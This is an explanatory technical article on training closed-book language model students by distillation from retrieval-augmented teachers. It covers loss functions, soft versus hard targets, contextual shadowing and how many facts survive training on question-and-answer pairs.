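# Closed-book language models distilled from retrieval-augmented teachers

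## What the teacher sees and the student does not

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It can answer a question by choosing one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts its training text well. A model whose training text often mentioned that Lima is the capital of Peru will usually give the right answer. That fact is spread through the weights, along with everything else the model learned, rather than stored in a list of capitals.

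A model can also answer with facts from outside its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and places them in the model's input with the question. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Some developers combine the two by having the teacher answer using retrieved documents and training the student on those answers. The student must then answer without documents. It is not obvious how much of the documents' content ends up in the student's weights, or in what form.

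### Retrieval and distillation

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had two parts. The retriever converted the question into a list of numbers, compared it with similar lists for 21 million Wikipedia passages, and returned the few passages that matched best. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then wrote an answer from the question and the passages. In one version, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

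$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's confidence in a passage and the second is the generator's confidence in the answer, given that passage.

The generator can still answer from its own weights. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. So a correct answer from a model with documents doesn't prove that the answer came from the documents.

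Distillation began as a way to squeeze a large network into a small one. With today's language models the aim is more often to draw out particular knowledge or skills by prompting the teacher, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*. The student can learn from two kinds of target. *Hard targets* are the teacher's written answer, which the student learns to reproduce token by token. Training lowers the quantity

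$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. *Soft targets* are the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens, which the student learns to match. They carry more information (the runner-up answers, and how close they came), but they require access to the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

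The teacher and student can be the same model. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes this as context distillation, in which a model answers a question with some text in its input, then trains to give that answer from the question alone.

### One question through the pipeline

Take "Who is the President of Peru?", an example that Lewis and colleagues give, and a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

1. The retriever searches the copy and returns a few passages. One of them states that Martín Vizcarra took office in March 2018.
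2. The teacher receives the question and the passages and writes "Martín Vizcarra".
3. The developer saves the question and the answer and drops the passages.
4. The student receives the question, and training adjusts its weights so that "Martín Vizcarra" becomes a more probable continuation.
5. The developer puts the question to the student with no passages and no search tool, and checks the answer.

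The model in step 2 is the *retrieval-augmented teacher*, and the model in steps 4 and 5 is the *closed-book student*. The term "closed-book" goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which gave models only the question to measure what their parameters stored and called the task closed-book question answering.

With hard targets, the student learns from the passage only what the teacher includes in its answers. The same passage may have named Vizcarra's predecessor, but unless an answer mentions that, the student gets no training on it. The student can also learn to refer to a passage it doesn't have. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that their students sometimes opened an answer with a phrase like "Based on the text..." with no passage in their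 input, because they had learned to imitate a teacher that had one.

Few experiments use all five steps to teach a student facts. *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) follows nearly the same procedure, but its student learns how to act. The teacher works through a task with retrieved hints, the researchers delete the hints from the record, and the student trains on what is left. Researchers who want to teach facts more often skip the search and give the teacher the right passage, or even the correct answer along with the question, as in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026). Other studies have no teacher and fine-tune a model (train it further) on a list of facts.

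A teacher that searches will sometimes retrieve the wrong passage and pass on a wrong answer, which a teacher given the correct answer should rarely do. Results from a teacher given the right text therefore probably overstate the quality of what a searching teacher would pass on. A searching teacher may also not need the search. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) points out that a question with many steps can still be easy for a teacher already familiar with the main people or places in it, so experiments have to check whether the teacher's answer came from a document.

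### Why developers drop the documents

The oldest reasons for withholding retrieved text from the student are to save time and computation. *QUILL* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2022) classifies search queries by what the user wants. Queries are short and often cryptic. For example, "ua 1234" is hard to interpret without search results showing that it is a United Airlines flight. Adding the titles or web addresses of retrieved pages helped a lot, but it increased the median input from 5 tokens to more than 150, and the computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the input length. Processing these longer inputs was too slow for a live search engine.

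Their solution had two stages. A "Professor" model with retrieved web addresses labelled 4 million queries. A "Teacher" of the same size, without retrieval, trained on those labels and then labelled the full set of 128 million. A very small "Student" trained on that set and saw only the query. (The Professor is the retrieval-augmented teacher in the sense used above.)

Compared with a mid-sized model that received only the query, the Professor improved the area under the ROC curve, a standard accuracy measure, by 5.3%, the Teacher by 3.4% and the Student by 2.0%. An otherwise identical student whose labels came from a model that had never learned from retrieval scored 0.9% below the baseline, so the Student kept some of the benefit of retrieval without access to the documents. It also lost a good part of that benefit, and Srinivasan and colleagues list these gaps among the limits of the work.

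QUILL demonstrates the pipeline well but is weak evidence about whether a student learns facts from its teacher, because the task on those shopping queries was a yes-or-no decision about intent. The Student only needed to learn that queries of a certain form tend to get a certain label, not that flight 1234 belongs to United.

There are other reasons to want such a student. A researcher may remove retrieval on purpose to see what training has changed in the weights. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Inject, Align, Recover* that retrieval may also be unavailable, or undesirable for privacy. Privacy can mean not sending confidential text to another company's servers, a concern that Xu and colleagues raise about commercial models in general. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a more elaborate design. The teacher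 reads the documents, while the student sees a meaningless placeholder for each document token and receives the content as a small set of extra weights computed from the document.

Leaving text out of a model's input does not keep the facts in that text secret if they have moved into the weights, because anyone who can question the model can still get them.

### Correcting and deleting what a model can state

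Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the documents a system retrieves from can change its answers without retraining. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

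A closed-book student has no files to replace, so if it absorbed the answer in the example above, it will keep giving that answer until someone retrains it, even though Vizcarra left office in 2020. The operator of a document store can also show a personnel file to one user and hide it from another, or erase it when the person concerned asks, but the student's weights are the same for every user, and erasing the file does not change them.

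Unlearning methods try to remove facts from a model's weights after training, but *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) reports that research on unlearning tends to find traces that are hard to eliminate fully. Partly for this reason, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) proposes models trained from the start to look facts up in a database, where a simple edit is meant to remove a fact.

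How worrying this is depends on how much the student absorbed. Deleting a set of documents removes nearly all access to their facts if the student kept 2% of them, but does little if it kept 80%. Someone who wants a useful student would prefer that it keep more, though it may fill the gaps with *invention*, meaning fluent, specific and false statements, often called hallucination.

### The closed-book baseline

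A student that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly without documents may have learned all 60 facts from the teacher, or none, because language models also learn many facts from their original training text. In the comparison by Lewis and colleagues, the largest closed-book model scored 34.5% on Natural Questions without a retrieving teacher, while the RAG system scored 44.5%. These scores measure *exact match*, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after trivial normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters.

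The necessary control is the *closed-book baseline*, meaning what the student could already answer without documents before distillation. A *new fact* is one the student could not state then. In an unusually clear case, Kou and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from a collection of Chinese documents. They supplied the right piece of text for each answer, so the model did not have to search. They then fine-tuned several small models on about 11,000 of these pairs and tested them on 575 others, giving them only the questions. Other language models judged the answers, and partly correct ones counted.

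| Student | Correct before training (%) | Correct after training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.2 | 53.0 | +23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 75.1 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 57.0 | −3.0 |

Qwen3-1.7B got worse during training but still finished with a higher score than Llama-3.2-3B, so the final score alone does not show how much a model learned. Kou and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the source documents, and Qwen3-4B did better than Llama-3.2-3B on every one. This is consistent with Qwen having trained on similar text, though they note that it does not establish this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that, in AI testing more broadly, many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks later used to test them, which inflates their scores, and that most developers do not track or disclose it.

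Subtracting the baseline is not quite enough either. A gain of 4.5 points could mean that the student learned a few facts and forgot none, or that it learned many and forgot nearly as many. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases. Training on question-and-answer pairs may also teach a model to recall facts it had already stored, so a stricter control would be a copy of the student fine-tuned in the same format on unrelated facts.

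It is simpler to start from a baseline near zero, and one way to get one is to keep facts out of the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on anonymised text scored 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart.

The more common way is to choose facts that the model cannot have seen. Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after their model's training data ended. Without search, the model answered 0% of the questions correctly before distillation. After distillation from a teacher that had the relevant material in its input, it got every detail right on 89% of them, still without search, and practically all of that must have come from the training. Invented facts about people and places that do not exist offer the same guarantee without relying on a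 cut-off date. However, a made-up person has no connection to anything else in the model's weights, while real new facts usually do.

### Amount, frequency and use

With the baseline out of the way, there are still three things to find out, and a single score tends to run them together.

One question is what share of new facts the student states correctly after training. Another is how that share changes with the number of *exposures*, where an exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the student's training data, in any wording. Peru's president might appear in forty of the teacher's answers and the mayor of a small Peruvian town in one, so an average over both is a poor estimate for either.

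The last is how flexibly the student can use what it kept. *Verbatim reproduction* means repeating a trained string, or answering only when the trained wording of the question recurs. *Flexible use* means answering correctly when someone asks for the fact in new words, in reverse ("Which country did Martín Vizcarra lead?"), or as one step of a longer inference. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs scored 80% on both direct and indirect questions. Their distillation method scored 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones, so its lead doubled from 9 to 18 percentage points.

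## How a retrieved fact reaches the student's weights

A fact enters the student's weights through small corrections at individual tokens. At each position in an answer, the student computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Training then raises or lowers each logit to bring the student closer to its target. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$, the slope of the loss is

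$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v) - p_T(v)$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $p_T$ is the target. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of methods in which a model teaches a less informed copy of itself, work through this step. Training raises the logit if the student's probability is too low and lowers it if it is too high, and the correction passes back through the network to the weights. The student never receives the document, so the document's contents can reach its weights only through these differences.

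### What hard and soft targets can carry

With hard targets, $p_T$ is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token, so the student gets no correction for a fact that the teacher leaves out of its answer. A developer who wants more of the document in the student's weights has to ask the teacher more questions about it or get longer answers.

Soft targets can carry a little more information than the answer alone. Suppose the passage about President Vizcarra also names the previous president, Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, and the teacher gives Vizcarra a probability of 0.95 and Kuczynski 0.03. The student then learns to rank Kuczynski above thousands of other names, although the target doesn't show what connects him to the office. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) gives this extra information as the reason for using soft targets.

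*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) formalized context distillation, in which the teacher's and student's initial predictions differ only because their inputs differ. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) also trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The student has to produce similar numbers without the document the teacher can consult, with the help of a small set of added parameters.

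A target with more information does not reliably teach the student more facts. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) compared the two kinds of target on research papers about language processing and on biomedical articles. They gave the teacher the right document without a search and trained a separate student for each document, using 600 to 1,300 questions about it. They then tested each student on roughly 100 other questions about the same document. The scores below run from 0 to 1. For the research papers, they measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For the biomedical articles, they measure how high the right answer ranks in a list of up to five.

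| Model and training | Llama-3.1-8B, papers | Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | Qwen3-8B, papers | Qwen3-8B, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no document | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Hard targets, no document | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Soft targets, no document | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Untrained, with the document | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

Hard targets worked better with Llama and soft targets with Qwen, on both sets of documents. The better kind of target closed 43% to 55% of the gap between the untrained model's performance with and without the document. Any benefit from soft targets was too small in this experiment to outweigh differences between the two models.

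### Soft labels can reveal what the student never saw

Soft targets can also transfer items that are missing from the student's training data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small language model, GPT-2, as the teacher to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers. They assigned each sequence to one of 1,000 classes at random, so no pattern could help a model guess the class of a sequence it had not seen.

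They then trained students of the same design on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. A student trained on 20% of the sequences classified 21% of the others correctly. Students trained on 50% and 80% classified 52% and 65% correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.1%.

The teacher stores all 6,000 items in the same weights, so the probabilities it gives to the 999 wrong classes for one sequence depend partly on what it has memorised about the other sequences. Each soft label therefore gives a student information about the teacher's weights, and with enough soft labels the student can reconstruct part of the teacher.

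Behrens and Zdeborová also studied a simpler model, which has two classes and computes its logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. Each example gives the student one linear equation in the teacher's unknown weights, so 1,600 independent examples are enough to solve for 1,600 weights. The student saw 80% of the teacher's data, and its accuracy on the other 20% passed 99% when the teacher had memorised about 2,000 items, of which the student had seen about 1,600.

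The effect depends on the small probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová used a high temperature: they divided the logits by a large number (20 for GPT-2) before converting them to probabilities, which gives unlikely classes a larger share. At low temperatures, a soft label is almost the same as a hard one and the extra information disappears. In small networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero also reduced accuracy on unseen items. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore suspect that the common practice of passing on only the top few probabilities would block the effect.

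These experiments used synthetic data and small models, and the GPT-2 teacher and students shared one architecture. A retrieval-augmented teacher also has a more basic limit. The leaked items were in the teacher's weights, whereas a retrieved document is in its input for one question and usually gone for the next. A soft target for the question about Peru may carry traces of the rest of that passage, or of facts the teacher had already memorised, but it cannot carry a fact that is only in a document the retriever did not fetch.

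### The best answer available without the document

Let $q$ be a question, $c$ the documents that the teacher receives with it, and $y$ an answer. With soft targets, the training loss is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q,c}\left[\sum_y p_T(y \mid q,c)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid q,c)}{p_S(y \mid q)}\right]$$

This is zero only if the two distributions are always identical. The difficulty is that the teacher's distribution can change with the documents, while the student has just one distribution for each question. Averaging the teacher's distributions over the documents that may accompany $q$ gives

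$$\bar p_T(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \mid q}\left[p_T(y \mid q,c)\right]$$

To find the best student, split the logarithm into two parts by multiplying and dividing by this average:

$$\log\frac{p_T(y \mid q,c)}{p_S(y \mid q)} = \log\frac{\bar p_T(y \mid q)}{p_S(y \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_T(y \mid q,c)}{\bar p_T(y \mid q)}$$

The first part does not contain $c$, so taking the expectation over documents simply replaces $p_T$ with $\bar p_T$ in front of it. The loss becomes

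$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar p_T(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid q)\right)\right] + I(Y;C \mid Q)$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the documents reveal about the teacher's answer once the question is known. It does not depend on the student, so training cannot reduce it. The other term falls to zero when $p_S = \bar p_T$. The best student therefore gives the average of the teacher's distributions, and the remaining loss is the mutual information. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the same result token by token in *Self-Distilled RLVR*.

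Suppose a developer asks the teacher "Who is the President of Peru?" many times, and the teacher searches a 2016 copy of Wikipedia half the time and a 2018 copy the other half. If the teacher always follows its documents, it gives Kuczynski a probability of one in the first case and Vizcarra a probability of one in the second. The best student gives each name a probability of one half. Its remaining loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), regardless of the model's size or how long it trains.

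Hard targets lead to the same average if the developer samples each answer from the teacher's distribution, because many sampled answers approximate that distribution. If the teacher always writes its most probable answer, the targets omit the less probable ones.

### Storing each question with its answer

Most pipelines retrieve from one fixed corpus with a fixed retriever, so the same question always returns the same documents. Given the question, the mutual information between the documents and the teacher's answer is therefore zero. If no training question repeats, the student never has to average over different answers to the same question, and a large enough student can reach zero training loss by memorising the teacher's answer to each one.

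Yang and colleagues treat the hidden information as uncertain even when each training question has only one reference solution, because the student can neither see the solution nor derive it from the question. This fairly describes a student facing a new question, but it does not set a lower bound on the training loss, since a student can memorise a fixed set of question-solution pairs without being able to derive any of the solutions.

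In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a student model answered reasoning questions about images while its teacher also had a worked solution. The student's accuracy on validation questions peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. It also referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that it did not have. They suggest that each update pushes the student towards the solution for one particular question, so it gradually stores links from questions to solutions. The problem was worst when they used only the teacher's most probable token as the training target, and milder when they used the teacher's full distribution over tokens.

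When a student is being taught facts, memorising the answer is the purpose of training, since the developer wants a link from "President of Peru" to "Vizcarra". In a reasoning task it is a defect, because a memorised solution to one problem is little help with the next. Robert and Qader conclude from work on mathematical reasoning that hidden information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. A closed-book student has only the question and its weights, so it can reconstruct a fact that training stored, or one that follows from what it stored, but not an unrelated fact about someone who never came up in training.

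Suppose someone asks for the birth year of a person who was not in the training data, and the question leaves thirty years equally plausible. The teacher retrieves a biography and gives the right year a probability close to 1. The student can do no better than give each year a probability of 1/30. Its loss is then ln 30, or 3.40 nats, and its answer is right one time in thirty.

The student's answer will still sound fluent, because the student was trained on "She was born in..." for many other people and only the year is hard to predict. If the teacher always found a biography during training, it always gave a year, so "I don't know" has almost no probability in the average that the student learned to match.

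Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested transfer to new questions with a teacher that actually searched. They trained each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the same answers without documents that it had given with retrieved passages. On questions from other documents, the students' closed-book word-overlap score changed by less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

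The argument above predicts this result, but the test is weak. Training used only 32 questions and three steps, so the result would look the same even if the students had not stored those 32 answers. In an exploratory run with one model, a training budget ten times as large made the result worse.

### Copying from the document instead of storing it

So far the student has trained without the document. Developers could instead leave it in the student's input during training and remove it only for the test, which may seem to help the student learn the material.

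The loss shows why it might not be. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.02 without the document and 0.95 with it. With a hard target, the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$-\ln 0.02 = 3.91 \qquad\qquad -\ln 0.95 = 0.05$$

The correction to the token's logit is also about twenty times larger without the document (0.98 against 0.05). A student that has the document can already do well by copying, so training has little left to correct, whereas a student without it has to store the fact in its weights.

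For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items, such as one announcing that mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. They gave each item to a teacher model, which wrote questions and answers about it without searching for any text. They then fine-tuned models on those pairs and tested them with separate multiple-choice questions, such as what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28).

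Park and colleagues found that models learned much more from training on questions and answers alone than from fine-tuning on the news items alone. When they put the news item before the same questions and answers, Qwen2.5 models of every size they tried learned almost nothing. They call this "contextual shadowing" and suggest that it happens because a model with the news in its input can already predict the answer, so it has little to learn from it.

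Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, found a milder version of the effect with longer and more realistic documents. They wanted a model that uses retrieved passages when they are relevant and otherwise relies on its weights. They had another model write questions and answers from technical manuals published after their model's training data ended, then fine-tuned their model on those questions and answers with passages in its input.

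In one experiment, questions on chapters 1 to 3 of a manual always came with irrelevant passages during training, and questions on chapters 4 and 5 always came with a relevant one. The comparison model was trained with PA-RAG, the method the paper proposes, which generates several answers to each question and mixes relevant and irrelevant passages at random. At test time, a search system supplied the passages and sometimes found none from the right document. The scores are the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

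| Chapters | Passages during training | Score when the search missed | Score when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Always irrelevant | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| 1–3 | Mixed (PA-RAG) | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| 4–5 | Always relevant | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| 4–5 | Mixed (PA-RAG) | 75.0 | 80.5 |

A model trained with a relevant passage always present scored 6.9 points below the comparison model when the search found no relevant passage. A model trained only with irrelevant passages showed no such loss, but it made worse use of good passages when the search succeeded. Bhushan and colleagues call this pattern *conditional memorization bias*, meaning that whether a model stores a fact or relies on its input depends on its training condition.

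The 6.9 points may understate the loss, because this kind of score counts ordinary words as well as facts. Before any fine-tuning, the model already scored 57.7 on the whole manual when the search missed.

In the same work, Bhushan and colleagues also compared a model trained on questions and answers alone with one that had a relevant passage for 40% of its training questions, and the results were mixed. On questions where the search missed, the model trained without passages scored higher on one manual (72.3 against 67.0) and lower on another (68.1 against 70.0). The comparison is imperfect because the first model answered without passages, while the second had irrelevant ones in its input. Still, it suggests that an occasional relevant passage in training does not always prevent storage, though the damage is clearest when every training question comes with one.

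### Raising the probability of an unlikely token

Removing the document creates a large loss, but some methods respond to it only weakly. The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The loss used so far, from teacher to student, is the forward KL. Many recent methods use the reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Cho and colleagues show that its slope is then

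$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\right]$$

The factor $p_S(v)$ in front makes the correction tiny for any token the student gives a very low probability, and a new fact often consists of such tokens. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.0001, and both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The forward KL then pushes the right token's logit up with a strength of 0.95, and the reverse KL with about 0.001.

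Cho and colleagues tested this on facts that no model could know beforehand. They wrote a document of 64 lines, each assigning a random code to a key, and gave it only to the teacher. In the easiest setting they highlight, students trained with the forward KL had learned all they could within 100 steps, while students trained with the reverse KL were still improving at step 400. When they drew the codes from a larger set of characters, each character became less predictable and the reverse KL fell further behind.

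It also matters who writes the student's training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, everything after that teaches it how to continue from X. It gets no practice at continuing from A or AB until it has learned to start with A. With the forward KL, students trained on their own text learned short codes but failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens. Students trained on the teacher's text scored close to perfect at every length.

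Both problems also appeared with real documents. On the biomedical articles, Llama students trained with the reverse KL scored between 0.309 and 0.324, whether the training text came from the teacher, the student or a mixture. With the forward KL they scored between 0.450 and 0.479. These figures compare methods after a fixed amount of training, and Cho and colleagues note that more computation or tuning could change the order. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose student also learned from its own answers, outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the 2025 disasters, so on-policy training is not always a poor way to teach facts.

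How closely the student should follow the teacher when they disagree depends on what the student is supposed to learn. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) aims to improve reasoning, so it treats strong disagreement as a sign that the teacher is relying on hidden information. It trains the student toward a geometric mixture of the two models, which multiplies their probabilities instead of averaging them. With an equal mixture, the token in the example above would have a target probability of about 0.04, compared with 0.95 from the teacher alone. This may protect the student from shortcuts in reasoning, but it would also keep it from learning most new facts.

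Cho and colleagues do the opposite and train the student to match the teacher most closely where the two models' predictions differ. Their Llama students scored 0.486 on the biomedical articles, compared with 0.324 under standard on-policy distillation. A version that uses the teacher more sparingly reached 0.469. In the document they examined in detail, that version gave the teacher more than half the weight at 3.8% of tokens before training, so a small share of the tokens accounted for most of the improvement.

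## How many facts survive training on question-and-answer pairs

A suitable loss lets a student store new facts but doesn't determine how many the student keeps. The published share of facts retained ranges from less than 10% to more than 80%. Most of these figures come from training on hard targets, using question-and-answer pairs drawn from documents. The experiments differ in how many documents they use, who wrote the answers and what they test, so the figures are hard to compare without knowing those differences.

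### 65 million questions from Wikipedia

Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, ran the largest early test. PAQ stands for Probably Asked Questions. The idea was to write down, in advance, the questions people are likely to ask about Wikipedia, together with their answers. The work took four steps:

1. A model ranked 21 million passages of 100 words by how likely people were to ask about them, and the researchers used the top 10 million.
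2. Other models picked out phrases that could serve as answers, such as names and dates.
3. A question generator took a passage and one of these answers and wrote a question to fit.
4. A filter answered the question, and the researchers kept the pair only if the two answers matched.

The filter was a retrieval-augmented reader that received only the question, fetched 50 passages from Wikipedia and answered from them. Questions that made sense only alongside their source passage therefore tended to fail. 65 million of the 279 million questions (23%) passed.

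Another model had already picked the answers out of the source passages, and the filter kept only those that matched the answer of a model that had searched for it. The pairs are therefore close to what a retrieval-augmented teacher would have produced, without many of the questions such a teacher would get wrong. Lewis and colleagues checked 50 questions by hand and judged 82% of them accurate. In one faulty pair, the basketball player Mitch Richmond's jersey number, 2, was given as the number of jerseys he had.

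The student was BART-large, a model with roughly 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues trained it for 70 passes through a mix of PAQ and the about 79,000 training pairs of Natural Questions, then finished training it on the Natural Questions pairs alone. For comparison, they built a system that stores all the pairs, finds the stored question most similar to a new one and returns its answer.

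Training on the 65 million extra question-and-answer pairs raised BART's exact match on Natural Questions from 26.5% to just 28.2%, and the final round of training raised it to 32.7%. The lookup system scored 47.3%.

### Gains and losses behind the total

The small rise from 26.5% to 28.2% is the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions. Sorting the test questions by what they share with the Natural Questions training set makes both changes visible. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) had sorted them this way in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checking 1,000 of them by hand.

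About 32% of the test questions repeat a training question in slightly different words. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matches the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 31% are new questions whose answers appear in the training set as answers to other questions. For the other 36%, neither the question nor the answer appears in the training set.

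| System | All questions (%) | Repeated question (%) | Only the answer repeated (%) | Neither repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Natural Questions only | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART, with PAQ | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| BART, with PAQ and a final round | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| Lookup in the stored pairs | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |

Without PAQ, BART could do little except repeat its training answers. Returning the answer to the most similar training question worked slightly better, at 26.7%.

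After training on PAQ, BART correctly answered 9.4% of the questions that share nothing with the Natural Questions training set, up from 0.8% without PAQ. Lewis, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that BART learned facts from PAQ, which probably explains most of the gain. Some of the gain may instead come from knowledge BART already had, which practice at answering questions made easier to recall. The study did not include a copy of BART trained on unrelated questions to rule this out.

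For every 100 test questions, training on PAQ added about 7.5 correct answers to new questions and lost about 5 on repeated ones, which explains the total score. The Natural Questions pairs were still in the training data, and each came up as often as any other pair, but together they made up only about 0.1% of the mixture. The final round of training recovered correct answers to repeated questions, but BART lost about one in eight of its correct answers to new ones, so brief later training was enough to overwrite some of what it had learned from PAQ.

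BART either did not store many of the PAQ facts it was trained on or could not recall them. On test questions that do not repeat a Natural Questions training question, BART answered about 16% correctly, while the lookup system, using the same question-and-answer pairs, answered about 32% correctly. In 89% of the cases where lookup succeeded, it had found a paraphrase of the test question, so BART had trained on most of those facts in nearly the same form, up to 70 times.

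### Asking for the trained answers back

To answer a question from a test like Natural Questions, the student must have stored the fact and must also recognise it in a new wording. Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, used an easier test that removed the second requirement. They trained language models on 14 million PAQ pairs for 70 passes, without trying to prevent memorisation. They then asked 4 million of the same questions, word for word, and counted how often the models reproduced the answer from training.

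Model size had a large effect on recall. The 12-layer model recalled more answers than the 6-layer model in every comparison. In the versions with a fixed parameter count, the larger model had about 162 million parameters and the smaller about 24 million.

Models with larger vocabularies also recalled more answers, even when the total number of parameters stayed the same. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens a tokenizer can use when it cuts up text, and the tokenizer's designer chooses its size before training. With a larger vocabulary, the tokenizer cuts a name like "buenos aires" into fewer, longer pieces.

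Kharitonov and colleagues think larger vocabularies help memorisation because they make the sequences shorter. To test this, they randomly replaced each occurrence of a token with one of two new tokens, which doubles the vocabulary without shortening the sequences. This made memorisation worse at first. In a related test, a one-layer network had to memorise an arbitrary label for each of 367,388 pairs of sentences. It got about 87% of the labels right with a vocabulary of 611 tokens and more than 98% with 18,336.

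Fewer tokens per fact may therefore mean more facts kept, which fits what later happened with a much smaller collection.

### An adapter trained on a few documents

Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, trained a compact version of Google's Gemma 4 to answer questions about between 1 and 99 documents. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's layers, and left the model's own weights fixed. The adapter's size depends on a setting called the rank.

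A strong language model read each document piece by piece and wrote the questions and answers, so this teacher was given the relevant text and did not retrieve it. For each fact, it wrote eight differently worded questions for training and two more for the test. The adapter first trained on the document text and paraphrases of it, so the pairs were not its only source of facts.

With 15 documents, the adapter gave the right answer to 84.2% of the questions about facts it had trained on. The base model without the documents scored about 0%, so practically all of this was new. The test had 2,009 questions, which at two per fact means roughly a thousand facts at most. (PAQ had tens of millions of pairs, many of them paraphrases of each other.)

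An earlier attempt on the same 15 documents had reached only 55.6% recall. Its answers were often long clauses, and many of its questions were about obscure details. Figuerola Hurtado shortened the answers to between one and six words and removed the obscure questions and duplicates, and recall rose by almost 29 points. No change to the adapter or the training method raised recall as much. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the shorter answers, because the test questions came from the same pool as the training questions and presumably became easier too.

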